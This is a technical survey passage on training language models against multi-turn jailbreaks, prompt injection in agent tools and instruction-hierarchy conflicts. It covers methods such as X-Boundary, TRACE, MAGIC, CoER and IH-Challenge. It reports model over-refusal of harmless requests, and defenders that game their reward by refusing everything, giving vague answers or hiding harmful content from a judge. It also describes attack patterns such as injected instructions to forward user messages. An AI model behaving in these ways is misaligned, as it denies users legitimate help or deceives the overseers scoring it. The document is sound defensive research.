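Training circuit breakers on escalating conversations is the obvious remedy, but it can also damage harmless replies. Harmful and harmless conversations often share a subject, vocabulary and several identical turns. For example, a discussion of how the author researched old locks may differ only in its last question from an attempt to get the ending. If the model's internal states for the two conversations are close together, moving one tends to move the other. Lu and colleagues found this kind of overlap after applying each of the existing methods they tested.

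X-Boundary adds a loss that separates them explicitly. It uses harmful replies $x^h$, refusals $x^r$, and helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful, $x^b$. Its three losses, each averaged over the training examples, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\cos(R_\theta(x^h), R_{\text{ref}}(x^h))\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert R_\theta(x) - R_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert_2$$

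$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\cos(R_\theta(x^r), R_{\text{ref}}(x^b))\right)$$

The erase loss is the circuit breaker. The retain loss keeps the states for ordinary conversations, refusals and the harmless lookalikes where they were. Under these two losses, most harmful states end up near the states for refusals. The separate loss therefore pushes the refusal states away from those of the lookalikes, so that the harmful states don't end up near the lookalikes too.

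The total loss is a weighted sum, and the weights change during training. For Llama 3 8B, the erase and separate losses start with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with 0. When training ends after 180 steps, the erase and separate losses have a weight of 4 and the retain loss has 6. Training therefore begins by separating harmful states from harmless ones, then increasingly repairs what this disturbed.

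The comparison also included gradient ascent, which makes harmful replies less likely by minimizing $\log P(y^- \mid h)$. This quantity has no lower limit. It is about −13.8 for a reply with a probability of one in a million and −20.7 for one in a billion, so training can keep lowering it after the reply has become practically impossible. The circuit-breaker loss stops decreasing once the model's internal representation of the harmful reply is at a right angle to the original one, so it is less likely to cause unlimited damage.

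The table gives Lu and colleagues' results in percent. Over-refusal is the average of four tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Model and training | ActorAttack success | Red Queen success | Crescendo success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 9.4 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 37.2 |
| + DPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 26.7 |
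| + gradient ascent | 38.5 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 18.6 |
| + circuit breakers | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 34.8 |
| + X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 8.2 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 21.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 46.7 |
| + DPO | 38.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 22.8 |
| + gradient ascent | 38.0 | 21.0 | 12.0 | 70.4 |
| + circuit breakers | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 31.1 |
| + X-Boundary | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |

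On Llama, X-Boundary is clearly better than supervised fine-tuning when over-refusal is included, although supervised fine-tuning resists attacks nearly as well. X-Boundary's attack success rate is close to that of circuit breakers, and it refuses less than half as many harmless requests. At the other extreme, Qwen trained with gradient ascent refuses 70% of harmless requests, so it naturally resists many attacks too.

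The methods trained on the same escalating conversations, but only X-Boundary also received up to 500 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with good answers. When Lu and colleagues added these examples to circuit breakers without the separate loss, Qwen's over-refusal fell from 31.1% to 19.4%, and adding that loss lowered it further to 11.9%. The extra data therefore produced about 60% of the improvement on Qwen and about 75% on Llama. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO might have benefited from the same examples, but the comparison doesn't test this.

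Still, the separate loss has an effect that data alone may not. On Mistral 7B, adding the harmless lookalikes to circuit breaker training raised the Red Queen attack's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%. Adding the separate loss as well lowered it to 13.5% and also reduced over-refusal.

The protection depends on which harmful states the model trains on. With only single-turn harmful examples, circuit breakers reduced ActorAttack's success on Qwen from 76.0% to 63.0%. Adding the escalating conversations lowered it to 15.5%, but ActorAttack had generated those conversations, so the test attacks were much like the training data. The same addition lowered Red Queen's success by only 6 points and Crescendo's by 18, partly because the single-turn examples had already reduced both substantially. Husieva and Alvarez found that different attack methods produce different directions inside the model,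 and that a direction learned from one method works less well on another. Erasing the states from one kind of escalation could therefore leave those from other kinds intact.

The ranking of methods may also change with the type of model. On a version of Llama 8B trained to reason at length before answering, circuit breakers only reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 77.5%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 44.5% and X-Boundary to 34.0%. X-Boundary also appeared to cause little over-refusal, but its published over-refusal rates are identical for this model and a similar Qwen model on all four tests, which looks like a copying error.

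All four tests also use isolated requests, so they don't measure over-refusal late in a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject.

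## Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own scored replies instead of replies that researchers collected beforehand. A developer can take the conversations from a recorded dataset or have an attacker model produce them during training. Recorded conversations take fewer resources and are easier to check, but they don't change as the model improves.

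### Assessing the conversation before each reply

*TRACE*, the August 2026 defence, uses recorded conversations to train a model to reason about the conversation as a whole. Before each reply, the model writes an assessment that the user doesn't see. It first lists signs of manipulation from a set of 11 types, such as flattery that seems to prepare for a later request, a claim of authority used as leverage, or questions that gradually narrow toward harm. It then makes the best case for a harmless reading of the conversation and the best case for a hostile one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives a risk score on the annotator's scale of 1 to 5, which determines whether the model answers fully, answers with caution or declines.

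With two ratings, the model can distinguish a conversation with good evidence for both a hostile and a harmless reading from one with little evidence for either. In tests where the hostile reading scored 5 or 6, the model shifted from declining to answering fully as the harmless reading's score rose from 2 to 8. The decisions were consistent with the ratings, but the ratings may not have caused them. A model could decide first and then write ratings to match, a known problem with written reasoning that the design tries to prevent. A better test would be to change the ratings by hand and see whether the reply changed too.

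The model's assessments change as attacks escalate. In attacks, it flagged at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, and by the seventh turn it declined 76% of the time. It flagged almost nothing in harmless multi-turn conversations.

### Scoring a reply

The first training stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches Llama 3.1 8B to write the assessment and a matching reply. To check Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels, two trained people also labelled 200 examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.81 and 0.82 with Claude about the right action, and 0.92 with each other.

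In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes eight assessments and replies for each of about 5,700 conversation histories. Each attempt gets a reward with three parts:

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{risk}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{signs}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{reply}}$$

The first part compares the model's risk score $j$ with the annotator's score $j^*$:

$$R_{\text{risk}} = \begin{cases} +1 & j = j^* \\ -0.2 & j = j^* + 1 \\ -0.4 & j = j^* - 1 \\ -1 & \text{if they differ by 2 or more} \end{cases}$$

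The penalty for underrating the risk by one point is twice the penalty for overrating it by one, because the researchers consider a missed attack the worse mistake. For larger errors, the penalty is the same in both directions. The penalty for a one-point error doesn't depend on whether the error changes the model's action. Rating a 5 as a 4 carries a penalty of 0.4, although the model should decline either way. Rating a 4 as a 3 carries the same penalty, although it turns a refusal into a cautious answer.

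$R_{\text{signs}}$ is 1 when the model's list of signs matches the annotator's. Each missed or invented sign lowers the score by 0.5 divided by the number of signs the annotator found, and the score can't go below −1. If the annotator found none, each invented sign lowers the score by 0.5.

Ratings from a judge model, Qwen3-8B, make up 80% of $R_{\text{reply}}$. The judge rates whether the reply refuses, whether it contains useful information and how harmful it is. If the model being trained should have declined, each rating becomes a number from −1 to 1 and the three are averaged. If it should have answered, fully or with caution, an outright refusal gets −1, the same as a harmful answer. The other 20% of $R_{\text{reply}}$ depends on whether the model's chosen action matches its own risk score.

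To see how the parts combine, suppose the annotator gives the first question about the detective novel a risk score of 1, the fourth a 3 and the fifth a 4. It finds no signs of manipulation at the first question and one sign, gradual escalation, at each of the other two.

| Question | Model's response | $R_{\text{risk}}$ | $R_{\text{signs}}$ | $R_{\text{reply}}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
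| 1. Who is staying at the house? | Scores it 1 and answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1. Who is staying at the house? | Scores it 4, invents a sign and refuses | −1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.70 |
| 4. Does the detective suspect either of those two? | Scores it 3, finds the sign and answers in general terms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4. Does the detective suspect either of those two? | Scores it 4, finds the sign and refuses | −0.2 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.16 |
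| 5. Which of the two is missing from the last chapter? | Scores it 4, finds the sign and refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5. Which of the two is missing from the last chapter? | Scores it 5, finds the sign and refuses | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 5. Which of the two is missing from the last chapter? | Scores it 3, finds the sign and answers in general terms | −0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 5. Which of the two is missing from the last chapter? | Scores it 2, misses the sign and names the guest | −1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.70 |

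The reward penalizes refusing to say who is staying at the house as much as revealing the murderer, so a model trained on it can't avoid a penalty by refusing early.

Training then compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the same question. If the four responses to the fifth question were the whole group, their average would be 0.28, and subtracting it from each reward would leave 0.72, 0.36, −0.10 and −0.98. Both refusals would become more likely. The general answer would become slightly less likely because its reward, though positive, was below the average.

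Although the model reads the whole conversation, it learns from one reply at a time. If it answers the fourth question carelessly, the reward doesn't account for how a user might exploit the mistake in later turns. *MTSA* continued each conversation to the end so that the reward included those turns.

### What the training achieved

The average attack success rate below covers seven multi-turn attack methods, five of which supplied training conversations. Compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answered fully, and all figures are percentages.

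| Model | Attack success | Compliance on PHTest | Compliance on XSTest | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 74.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| *TRACE*, after supervised fine-tuning | 29.0 | 85.8 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| *TRACE*, after reinforcement learning | 14.5 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| STAIR | 31.4 | 44.1 | 62.0 | 53.1 |

Reinforcement learning halved the attack success rate that remained after supervised fine-tuning, and the model began answering more harmless requests again. This combination is impressive because the methods in the previous section usually lowered attack success at the expense of compliance with harmless requests. But the second stage also introduced the 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. Supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations might also have recovered some of the lost compliance, and the experiment doesn't separate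 the effect of the data from that of the method.

The researchers repeated the training on Qwen3-8B, and the average attack success rate fell from 77.0% to 13.8%. They report no over-refusal results for that model. On Llama, scores on four of five general ability tests stayed within two points of the original model's, and the fifth rose by almost seven points.

STAIR, an earlier method, also trains a model to reason about safety, but *TRACE* found that its released version complied with fewer than half of the harmless PHTest requests. In one case, a composer asked for a melody for an erotic film. STAIR's reasoning focused on the type of film and ended in a refusal, although the request was only for music. *TRACE* argues that STAIR settles on a label at the start and then reasons toward it without considering a second interpretation.

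This explanation fits the examples, but the training data also differed. STAIR learned from 50,000 single-turn examples and no multi-turn attacks. Given that, its 31.4% attack success rate is quite good, although over-refusal probably lowered the rate somewhat, as it did with gradient ascent.

The assessment adds an average of 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations, or about 5,000 over twenty turns. The average rises to 348 on PHTest and 521 during attacks. STAIR uses more tokens in all three settings (594, 499 and 660). During attacks, STAIR writes more reasoning when it answers (825 tokens) than when it refuses (224). The *TRACE* model does the opposite, writing 403 tokens when it answers fully and 687 when it refuses.

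The tests used only English text, and attackers may find forms of manipulation outside the 11 types. The researchers also warn that someone who knows the assessment's format could try to manipulate it directly. Both over-refusal tests use single requests, as the over-refusal tests for X-Boundary do.

### Training against a live attacker

A fixed dataset of attacks becomes less useful as the defender improves. When all eight replies to a conversation get the same reward, no reply scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from that conversation. If the defender already handles 95% of the recorded attacks perfectly, most of the computation spent on the dataset is wasted. An attacker that trains alongside the defender can keep looking for cases where the defender still fails.

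*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and the defender as separate models. The attacker rewrites a plain request so that it is harder to tell whether the request is harmful. Half of the 30,000 requests are harmful and half are harmless, and the attacker makes the harmless ones look suspicious. The attacker first needed supervised fine-tuning on examples of rewriting, because an ordinary assistant refused the task too often.

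The two models then take turns training. While the attacker is frozen, the defender writes a group of replies to each rewritten request and learns from their rewards. Then the defender is frozen and the attacker learns in the same way. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, rewards the defender for safe replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite of the defender's reward, plus a small amount for following the required format, so it gains when the defender either answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

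The paper proves that the defender would be safe if both models reached a perfect solution to this game. Let $r(a,d)$ be the defender's reward for reply $d$ to attack $a$, with negative values meaning that the reply is unsafe. If a refusal or another safe reply always earns at least zero, then

$$\max_d r(a,d) \;\geq\; r(a,\text{safe reply}) \;\geq\; 0$$

A perfect defender's replies all reach this maximum, so they are safe even in response to attacks the attacker never tries. Real training doesn't guarantee this, because the defender practises only on the attacks it receives, and what counts as safe depends on what the classifier rewards.

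The method greatly reduced attack success on single requests, from 36.5% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5 7B on one set of disguised harmful requests. To extend it to several turns, Wen and colleagues only changed the attacker's instructions so that it would consider earlier replies, and added no multi-turn supervised training. Against Rahman and colleagues' X-Teaming attack, the share of harmful goals reached in at least one of ten attempts fell from 94.9% to 85.4%, and the success rate of individual attempts fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

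The researchers call the multi-turn improvement substantial, but an attacker with ten attempts could still achieve most of the goals. The contrast with the single-request results suggests that training against rewritten requests transfers only weakly to conversations.

### What the live attacker contributed

Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B in percent.

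| Training | Attack success, disguised harmful requests | Compliance, disguised harmless requests | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Defender alone, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Live attacker without initial training | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Live attacker, defender also reasons before replying | 13.6 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
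| Full method | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

The full method has the highest attack success rate of the trained versions, but it refuses far fewer harmless requests. When the defender was trained without an attacker, on plain harmful requests, it refused about half of the harmless requests that had elaborate wording, apparently because it had learned to treat the wording itself as a warning. In the full method, a live attacker keeps producing harmless requests that look suspicious, and the defender loses points for refusing them.

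Making the defender reason before replying reduced XSTest compliance to 70.0%. *TRACE* reports the opposite effect, but its model was given labelled examples of the reasoning and rewarded for accurate reasoning. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to prevent over-refusal.

### Defenders that exploit the reward

A defender can also score well in training by refusing everything, if the reward allows it. *TRACE* showed this by replacing the judge's three ratings with a single harm rating and removing the harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. Refusing was then the safest way to earn a good score, because a refusal almost never contains anything harmful. The resulting model looked better on attack results alone, with X-Teaming's success rate at 0.8%, compared with 20.8% for the full method. But it was the worse model, because it refused 36.7% of harmless PHTest requests, up from 7.0%.

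A model can also exploit the reward more subtly by giving short answers. A vague sentence or two is unlikely to contain anything harmful and can still get partial credit for answering. The *TRACE* reward counters this by reducing the credit by up to 30% for answers much shorter than the reference.

The defender may also learn to fool the judge, for example by hiding a harmful answer inside a story that the judge rates harmless. If the reward were the harm rating alone, this reply would get full marks. With the three ratings for a request the model should decline, it gets $(-1-1+1)/3$, or about −0.33, because it still complied and gave useful information. The final tests also used other judges, so the reported improvement doesn't depend on Qwen3-8B's ratings.

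*MAGIC* is more exposed to this problem because Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward and also judged most of the safety tests. On HarmBench's plain harmful requests, attack success fell from 25.0% before training to 1.9% after with Qwen3Guard as the judge, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% in a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge. The much wider gap between the judges after training is what one would expect if the defender had partly learned to produce responses that Qwen3Guard rates as safe, though differences between the test set-ups could account for some of it.

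### Attackers that adapt during a task

A program can check the outcomes of some tasks, which removes the need for a judge model. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to resist instructions planted in the results of their tools. An agent might look up a hotel booking and find an instruction on the page to forward the user's messages. The attacker can plant several such instructions during one task and revise the later ones after seeing how the agent responded. The attacker adapts over many steps, much as in an escalating dialogue, but here the user is innocent.

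At the end of each task, programs check the agent's actions or the final state of its tools. The defender gets 1 if it completed the task and the attack failed, −0.2 if it failed at the task but resisted the attack, and −1 if the attack succeeded. Training spreads this result across all the defender's steps, so an early decision can get credit or blame for what happened later.

If $S$ is the share of tasks the agent completes safely and $A$ is the attack success rate, the average reward is

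$$S - 0.2(1-S-A) - A = 1.2S - 0.8A - 0.2$$

An agent that abandoned every task would average −0.2, which is worse than the roughly −0.06 that the original model would average with no defence. The original model completed 39.6% of tasks safely and gave in to 41.3% of attacks.

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3.5 9B for both roles and compared several kinds of training on 1,187 cases with an adaptive attacker. They report results as percentages averaged over three evaluation runs.

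| Training | Attack success | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Live attacker | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| Live attacker, with past opponents | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| Same, followed by supervised refinement | 0.2 | 76.2 |

The live attacker was better than fixed attacks by only three points on attack success and six on safe completion. Most of the improvement came from the final supervised refinement, in which two stronger models carried out tasks while the trained attackers tried to mislead them. Programs kept only the runs in which the model finished the task safely, and the defender learned to imitate those.

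Live training still contributed to that last stage. In a separate comparison, demonstrations collected under fixed attacks reduced the original model's attack success rate to 15.0%, and those collected under the trained attackers reduced it to 6.0%. Starting from the defender trained against live attackers, instead of the original model, lowered it further to 0.3%. A developer with access to strong models could get much of the benefit by using trained attackers to collect demonstrations, without training the defender by reinforcement learning. That could save a lot of computation, since live training used 56 GPUs, compared with four for the reinforcement learning stage of *TRACE*.

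### Attackers that stop exploring

An attacker rewarded only for success gains little from trying a second approach while the first one works. Once the defender learns to resist that approach, the attacker may switch to another, and the defender may gradually lose its resistance to the first. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues kept earlier versions of both models and trained the current ones against them in half of the attacked tasks. Earlier attackers expose the defender to old approaches again, and earlier defenders give the attacker more varied behaviour to exploit.

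The defender benefited only slightly, as the table shows, and the attacker improved more. In a separate single-run test against the original model, an attacker trained with past opponents succeeded 65.7% of the time, compared with 58.2% for one trained without them.

It can be hard to tell when an attacker has stopped exploring. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another and found that the attacker improved quickly at first, then more and more slowly. They interpret this as the two models approaching a balance, but an attacker that had stopped exploring would produce much the same pattern. They did find that the attacker combined known disguises in new ways, but they acknowledge that its exploration depends heavily on its initial training and ability.

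When four of the trained attackers each had two attempts at every case, the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded against the final *CoER* defender rose from 0.3% to 5.0%. Zhang and colleagues also froze that defender and continued training an attacker against it, but the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6%.

These attackers all came from the same model family as the defender, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses that these attackers missed. Their results on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, support that concern. Live training reduced attack success from 37.4% to 15.8%, but the supervised refinement that had nearly eliminated successful attacks in the main test reduced it only to 14.1%.

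## Training models to keep instruction priorities over many turns

Most of the training described so far teaches a model to recognize harm. A developer can also teach it whose instructions take priority, a ranking researchers call the instruction hierarchy. If an operator forbids something at the start of a conversation and a user asks for it forty messages later, the model can refuse because the operator outranks the user, without having to decide whether the user has been gradually leading up to the request. Nearly all of this training uses very short prompts, so its value in long conversations depends on how well it generalizes to them.

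### A ranking without a turn number

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced the idea that models should defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict, much as computers give some programs more authority than others. They compared a language model without such priorities to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because any text in the prompt can take control of the model, whoever wrote it.

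The original hierarchy had three ranks: system messages from the company that provides the model, user messages, and the output of tools such as search engines. OpenAI later ranked developer messages, which come from people who build applications on the model, between system and user messages. Wallace and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

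Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. (They are a different group from the Guo and colleagues of *MTSA*.) Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, starting with the highest. The set of permitted replies is then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

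The model should therefore follow a lower-priority instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-priority one. The assistant that must not reveal the detective novel's ending might receive these three messages.

| Message | Instruction | Replies still permitted |
|---|---|---|
| System | Never reveal the ending | Any reply that keeps the ending secret |
| Developer | Answer in French | French replies that keep the ending secret |
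| User | Name the murderer | The same as before, because none of those replies names the murderer |

The assistant should reply in French without naming the murderer. If the user had asked how many chapters the book has, the assistant should have answered, because it could have done so without breaking either rule.

Each step either shrinks the set of allowed replies or leaves it unchanged, so a lower-ranked message can never restore a reply that a higher-ranked one has ruled out. This holds for the fiftieth user message as well as the first. In many-shot attacks, models usually became less resistant as the number of examples grew, which would not happen with a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly.

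To apply the rule, the model has to notice a conflict, which an escalating dialogue makes difficult. For example, asking which guest is missing from the last chapter breaks the rule about the ending only in light of earlier answers. The formula also applies to a role's instructions as a whole, so a model following it literally would reject a harmless request for a short answer along with the request for the murderer's name. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, sensibly correct this by having the model reject only the conflicting parts and help with the rest.

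### How IH-Challenge trains the ranking

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026), a post that accompanied the dataset, describes three problems with the obvious approach of generating conflicting instructions and rewarding the right response. A model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, even if it correctly identifies which one takes priority. The judge that assigns the reward can be wrong. A model may also learn to refuse everything because that earns a high reward.

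In one example from the *IH-Challenge* paper, a system message required the model to label a text "positive", "negative" or "neutral" and write nothing else. A developer message then called for a capital letter. The model correctly replied "positive" in lowercase, but the judge, another language model, wrongly marked the attack as successful.

Guo and colleagues avoid such mistakes by using only tasks that a short Python program can grade. A language model writes a high-priority instruction, a grading program, and a few replies that should pass or fail. The researchers discard tasks whose program misgrades those replies, then review the rest by hand. The program checks only the high-priority instruction, so it stays valid whatever the lower-priority message contains. Using only program-graded tasks excludes harmful requests that no simple program could judge, and the tasks are mostly about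 words, formats and secret numbers.

Some tasks have a single constraint, such as including the word "kiwi" in every reply, and others combine two to six. In another group, the model must find a piece of information in a message, such as the last city mentioned, and report it in a strict format.

The remaining tasks penalize over-refusal. For example, the system message might contain a secret PIN while the user asks for a made-up one to use in a test. An attacker model rewords this harmless request to make it look forbidden, and the model being trained fails if it refuses.

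During training, an attacker model with no safety training writes the lower-priority message for each task. It has a fixed number of attempts to try a message on the current version of the defender, the model being trained, and revise it based on whether the reply passed. The final version goes into the prompt, the defender writes several replies, and reinforcement learning makes the passing ones more likely. The researchers also mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the defender's general ability.

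The attacker's weights never change, unlike those of the attackers in *MAGIC* and *CoER*. Its messages still get harder to resist because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving. Training only the defender is simpler than training two models at once, but a frozen attacker may never find approaches that a trained one would learn.

### Better obedience without more refusals

Training GPT-5-Mini this way produced GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so the failure rate fell by more than 60%. Some of the tests resemble the training tasks, while others have quite different content.

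The training also made the model safer, even though it didn't consist of refusing harmful requests. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% on difficult conversations like those in ChatGPT, with little change in helpfulness. A plausible explanation is that the model treats a harmful request as a lower-priority instruction that conflicts with the policy. The improvement depends on someone having written that policy.

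Scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed. But GPT-5-Mini's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on everyday replies fell from 71% to 66%, and a separate user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Ackerman and Panickssery's training against many-shot attacks had a similar side effect.

The researchers left out some tasks to see which ones mattered. Higher scores are better in every column, including over-refusal, where a higher score means the model responded correctly to more harmless requests.

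| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal score | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the tasks against over-refusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Only combined constraints and strict reporting | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Removing the tasks meant to prevent over-refusal made the model look slightly more robust and safer, but cut its helpfulness from 0.773 to 0.613. *TRACE* found the same pattern when it removed its harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

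The version in the last row of the table also had no tasks against over-refusal, yet its helpfulness was 0.751. Unlike the version above it, it left out the single-constraint tasks, so those seem to have caused most of the drop in helpfulness. This makes sense because a model can pass many of them by refusing, such as the ones about keeping a password secret. Refusing is less likely to work when the reply must also include a certain word and be valid JSON. Making tasks harder to pass by refusing may therefore prevent much of the over-refusal, with the tasks against over-refusal correcting the rest.

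### From two messages to a conversation

OpenAI describes each training task as essentially two messages, one from a more privileged role and one from a less privileged role. The four tasks printed in the paper each have one system or developer message and one user message, which the attacker writes. The defender therefore learns to resist a single message at the start of a conversation, and any improvement on longer conversations is transfer from that training.

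One such test uses multi-turn conversations in which people had tried to make earlier OpenAI models break the hierarchy. Training raised robustness from 0.84 to 0.95 when system and user messages conflicted, and from 0.83 to 0.95 when developer and user messages conflicted. In both cases, it removed about 70% of the failures.

Robustness in conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86, and the paper doesn't explain why. The reason may be that all four printed training tasks put the attack in the user message, although the paper also prints examples of attacks in developer messages. The lack of improvement matters to a provider that relies on system messages to enforce its policy across applications written by other companies.

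Still, the improvement with users is encouraging because the test conversations differ from the training data in both content and number of turns. The main limitation is that Guo and colleagues report one average for each type of conflict, not broken down by conversation length. Performance could decline in later turns even with an average of 0.95. The users' messages also came from attacks on older models, so they couldn't respond to what GPT-5-Mini-R wrote.

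A second test in the paper uses 504 cases from RealGuardrails, which Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* from system messages that people had written for real assistants. Each prompt contains 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of an unrelated task, such as translation, which may distract the model from its instructions. These demonstrations are like the shots of a many-shot attack, but harmless. GPT-5-Mini-R improved from 0.88 to 0.95. The paper again reports only a single average, although separate scores for 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations would have given a rough curve.

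Mu and colleagues studied the effect of length in their own experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 151,000 examples, including realistic conflicts between system and user, then used DPO to train it toward replies that followed the system message. The resulting model followed system messages better than GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with its instruction hierarchy methods.

Even after all this training, the test became harder as the number of demonstrations increased when they were spread over several turns, but not when the same kind of demonstrations were put in a single user message. This is probably because the demonstrations in the multi-turn version look like the assistant's own earlier replies, so the model appears to have been ignoring its instructions for some time.

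The training data may have contributed too. Only one of the eight sources in the supervised mixture was multi-turn, and it consisted of ordinary conversations with GPT-4. The examples written to teach the model to obey the system message all had a single turn. The model had therefore practised resisting a conflicting message, but not in a conversation that had already strayed from the system message. The researchers didn't test whether adding such conversations would have helped.

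### Reasoning about which instruction wins

Zheng and colleagues found much stronger transfer with a small single-turn dataset of 7,192 examples. They started with user requests paired with system messages that set checkable rules, such as highlighting at least eight sections of the reply. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote half of the requests to conflict with those rules, for example by asking for no special formatting.

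The model first reasons about how the two messages relate, then answers. A program checks whether the answer follows the system message's rule, and the result is the reward. Like *IH-Challenge*, this method uses no judge, but its conflicting messages are fixed rather than generated by an attacker that adapts to the model. Guo and colleagues argue that fixed data is less adversarial and more likely to cause over-refusal.

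Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on the multi-turn part of IHEval, a benchmark of conflicts between instructions from different roles. With reasoning but no special training, the model scored 28.6% when instructions conflicted. Telling it to consider the instruction hierarchy raised this to 40.6%, and training raised it to 84.5%. Its score also rose slightly when the instructions agreed, from 87.9% to 92.3%, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore users.

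Training on conflicting messages and training with reasoning both improved the results. The trained model scored 63.5% across all the conflicts in IHEval, including single-turn ones, compared with 54.0% when trained only on messages that agreed and 45.3% when trained without reasoning. The version without reasoning also answered fewer harmless requests in a separate safety test (77.6% compared with 97.6%).

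This training also transferred to refusal. The dataset has no safety examples, but when the researchers put safety rules in the system message, the success rate of disguised harmful requests fell from 64% to 41%. That is a real improvement, but the resulting model is still not safe. The researchers say that multi-turn dialogue and automated attacks need more testing.

### Rules that wear away

The most direct evidence of decline over several turns comes from *IHDec* (Liu, Jang et al., 2026), which tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with role-specific embeddings. These are extra numbers that mark each token as coming from the system, the user or another role. In principle, they should help the model keep the roles apart throughout a conversation.

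The tests again used IHEval's formatting rules. A system message might require capital letters, for example, while the user asks for lower case. The table gives accuracy in percent when the instructions conflict. It also includes a Qwen3 8B model trained with Zheng and colleagues' method.

| Model | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without hierarchy training | 15.1 | 31.2 |
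| Llama 3.1 8B, with role embeddings | 26.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, without hierarchy training | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to reason about conflicts | 47.6 | 51.7 |

The model with role embeddings lost more than half of its accuracy. It did worst when the user contradicted the system instructions both earlier in the conversation and in the latest message, even though those instructions are supposed to hold however often a user objects.

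Liu and colleagues conclude that existing training doesn't hold up over several turns, but their results are less clear. The model trained to reason about conflicts did slightly better with several turns than with one, and the untrained Llama did twice as well with several turns as with one. This could be because the multi-turn tests include conversations where only an earlier message conflicts with the system message, which are probably easier. If they are easier, the decline with role embeddings is more striking.

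That model may be a poor example of hierarchy training. Even when the system and user instructions agreed, it scored only 42.1% with one turn, compared with 66.1% for the untrained Llama. Mu and colleagues also tried role embeddings, which usually helped a little and sometimes hurt. The result is good evidence that marking roles isn't enough, but weaker evidence about methods such as *IH-Challenge*, which Liu and colleagues didn't test.

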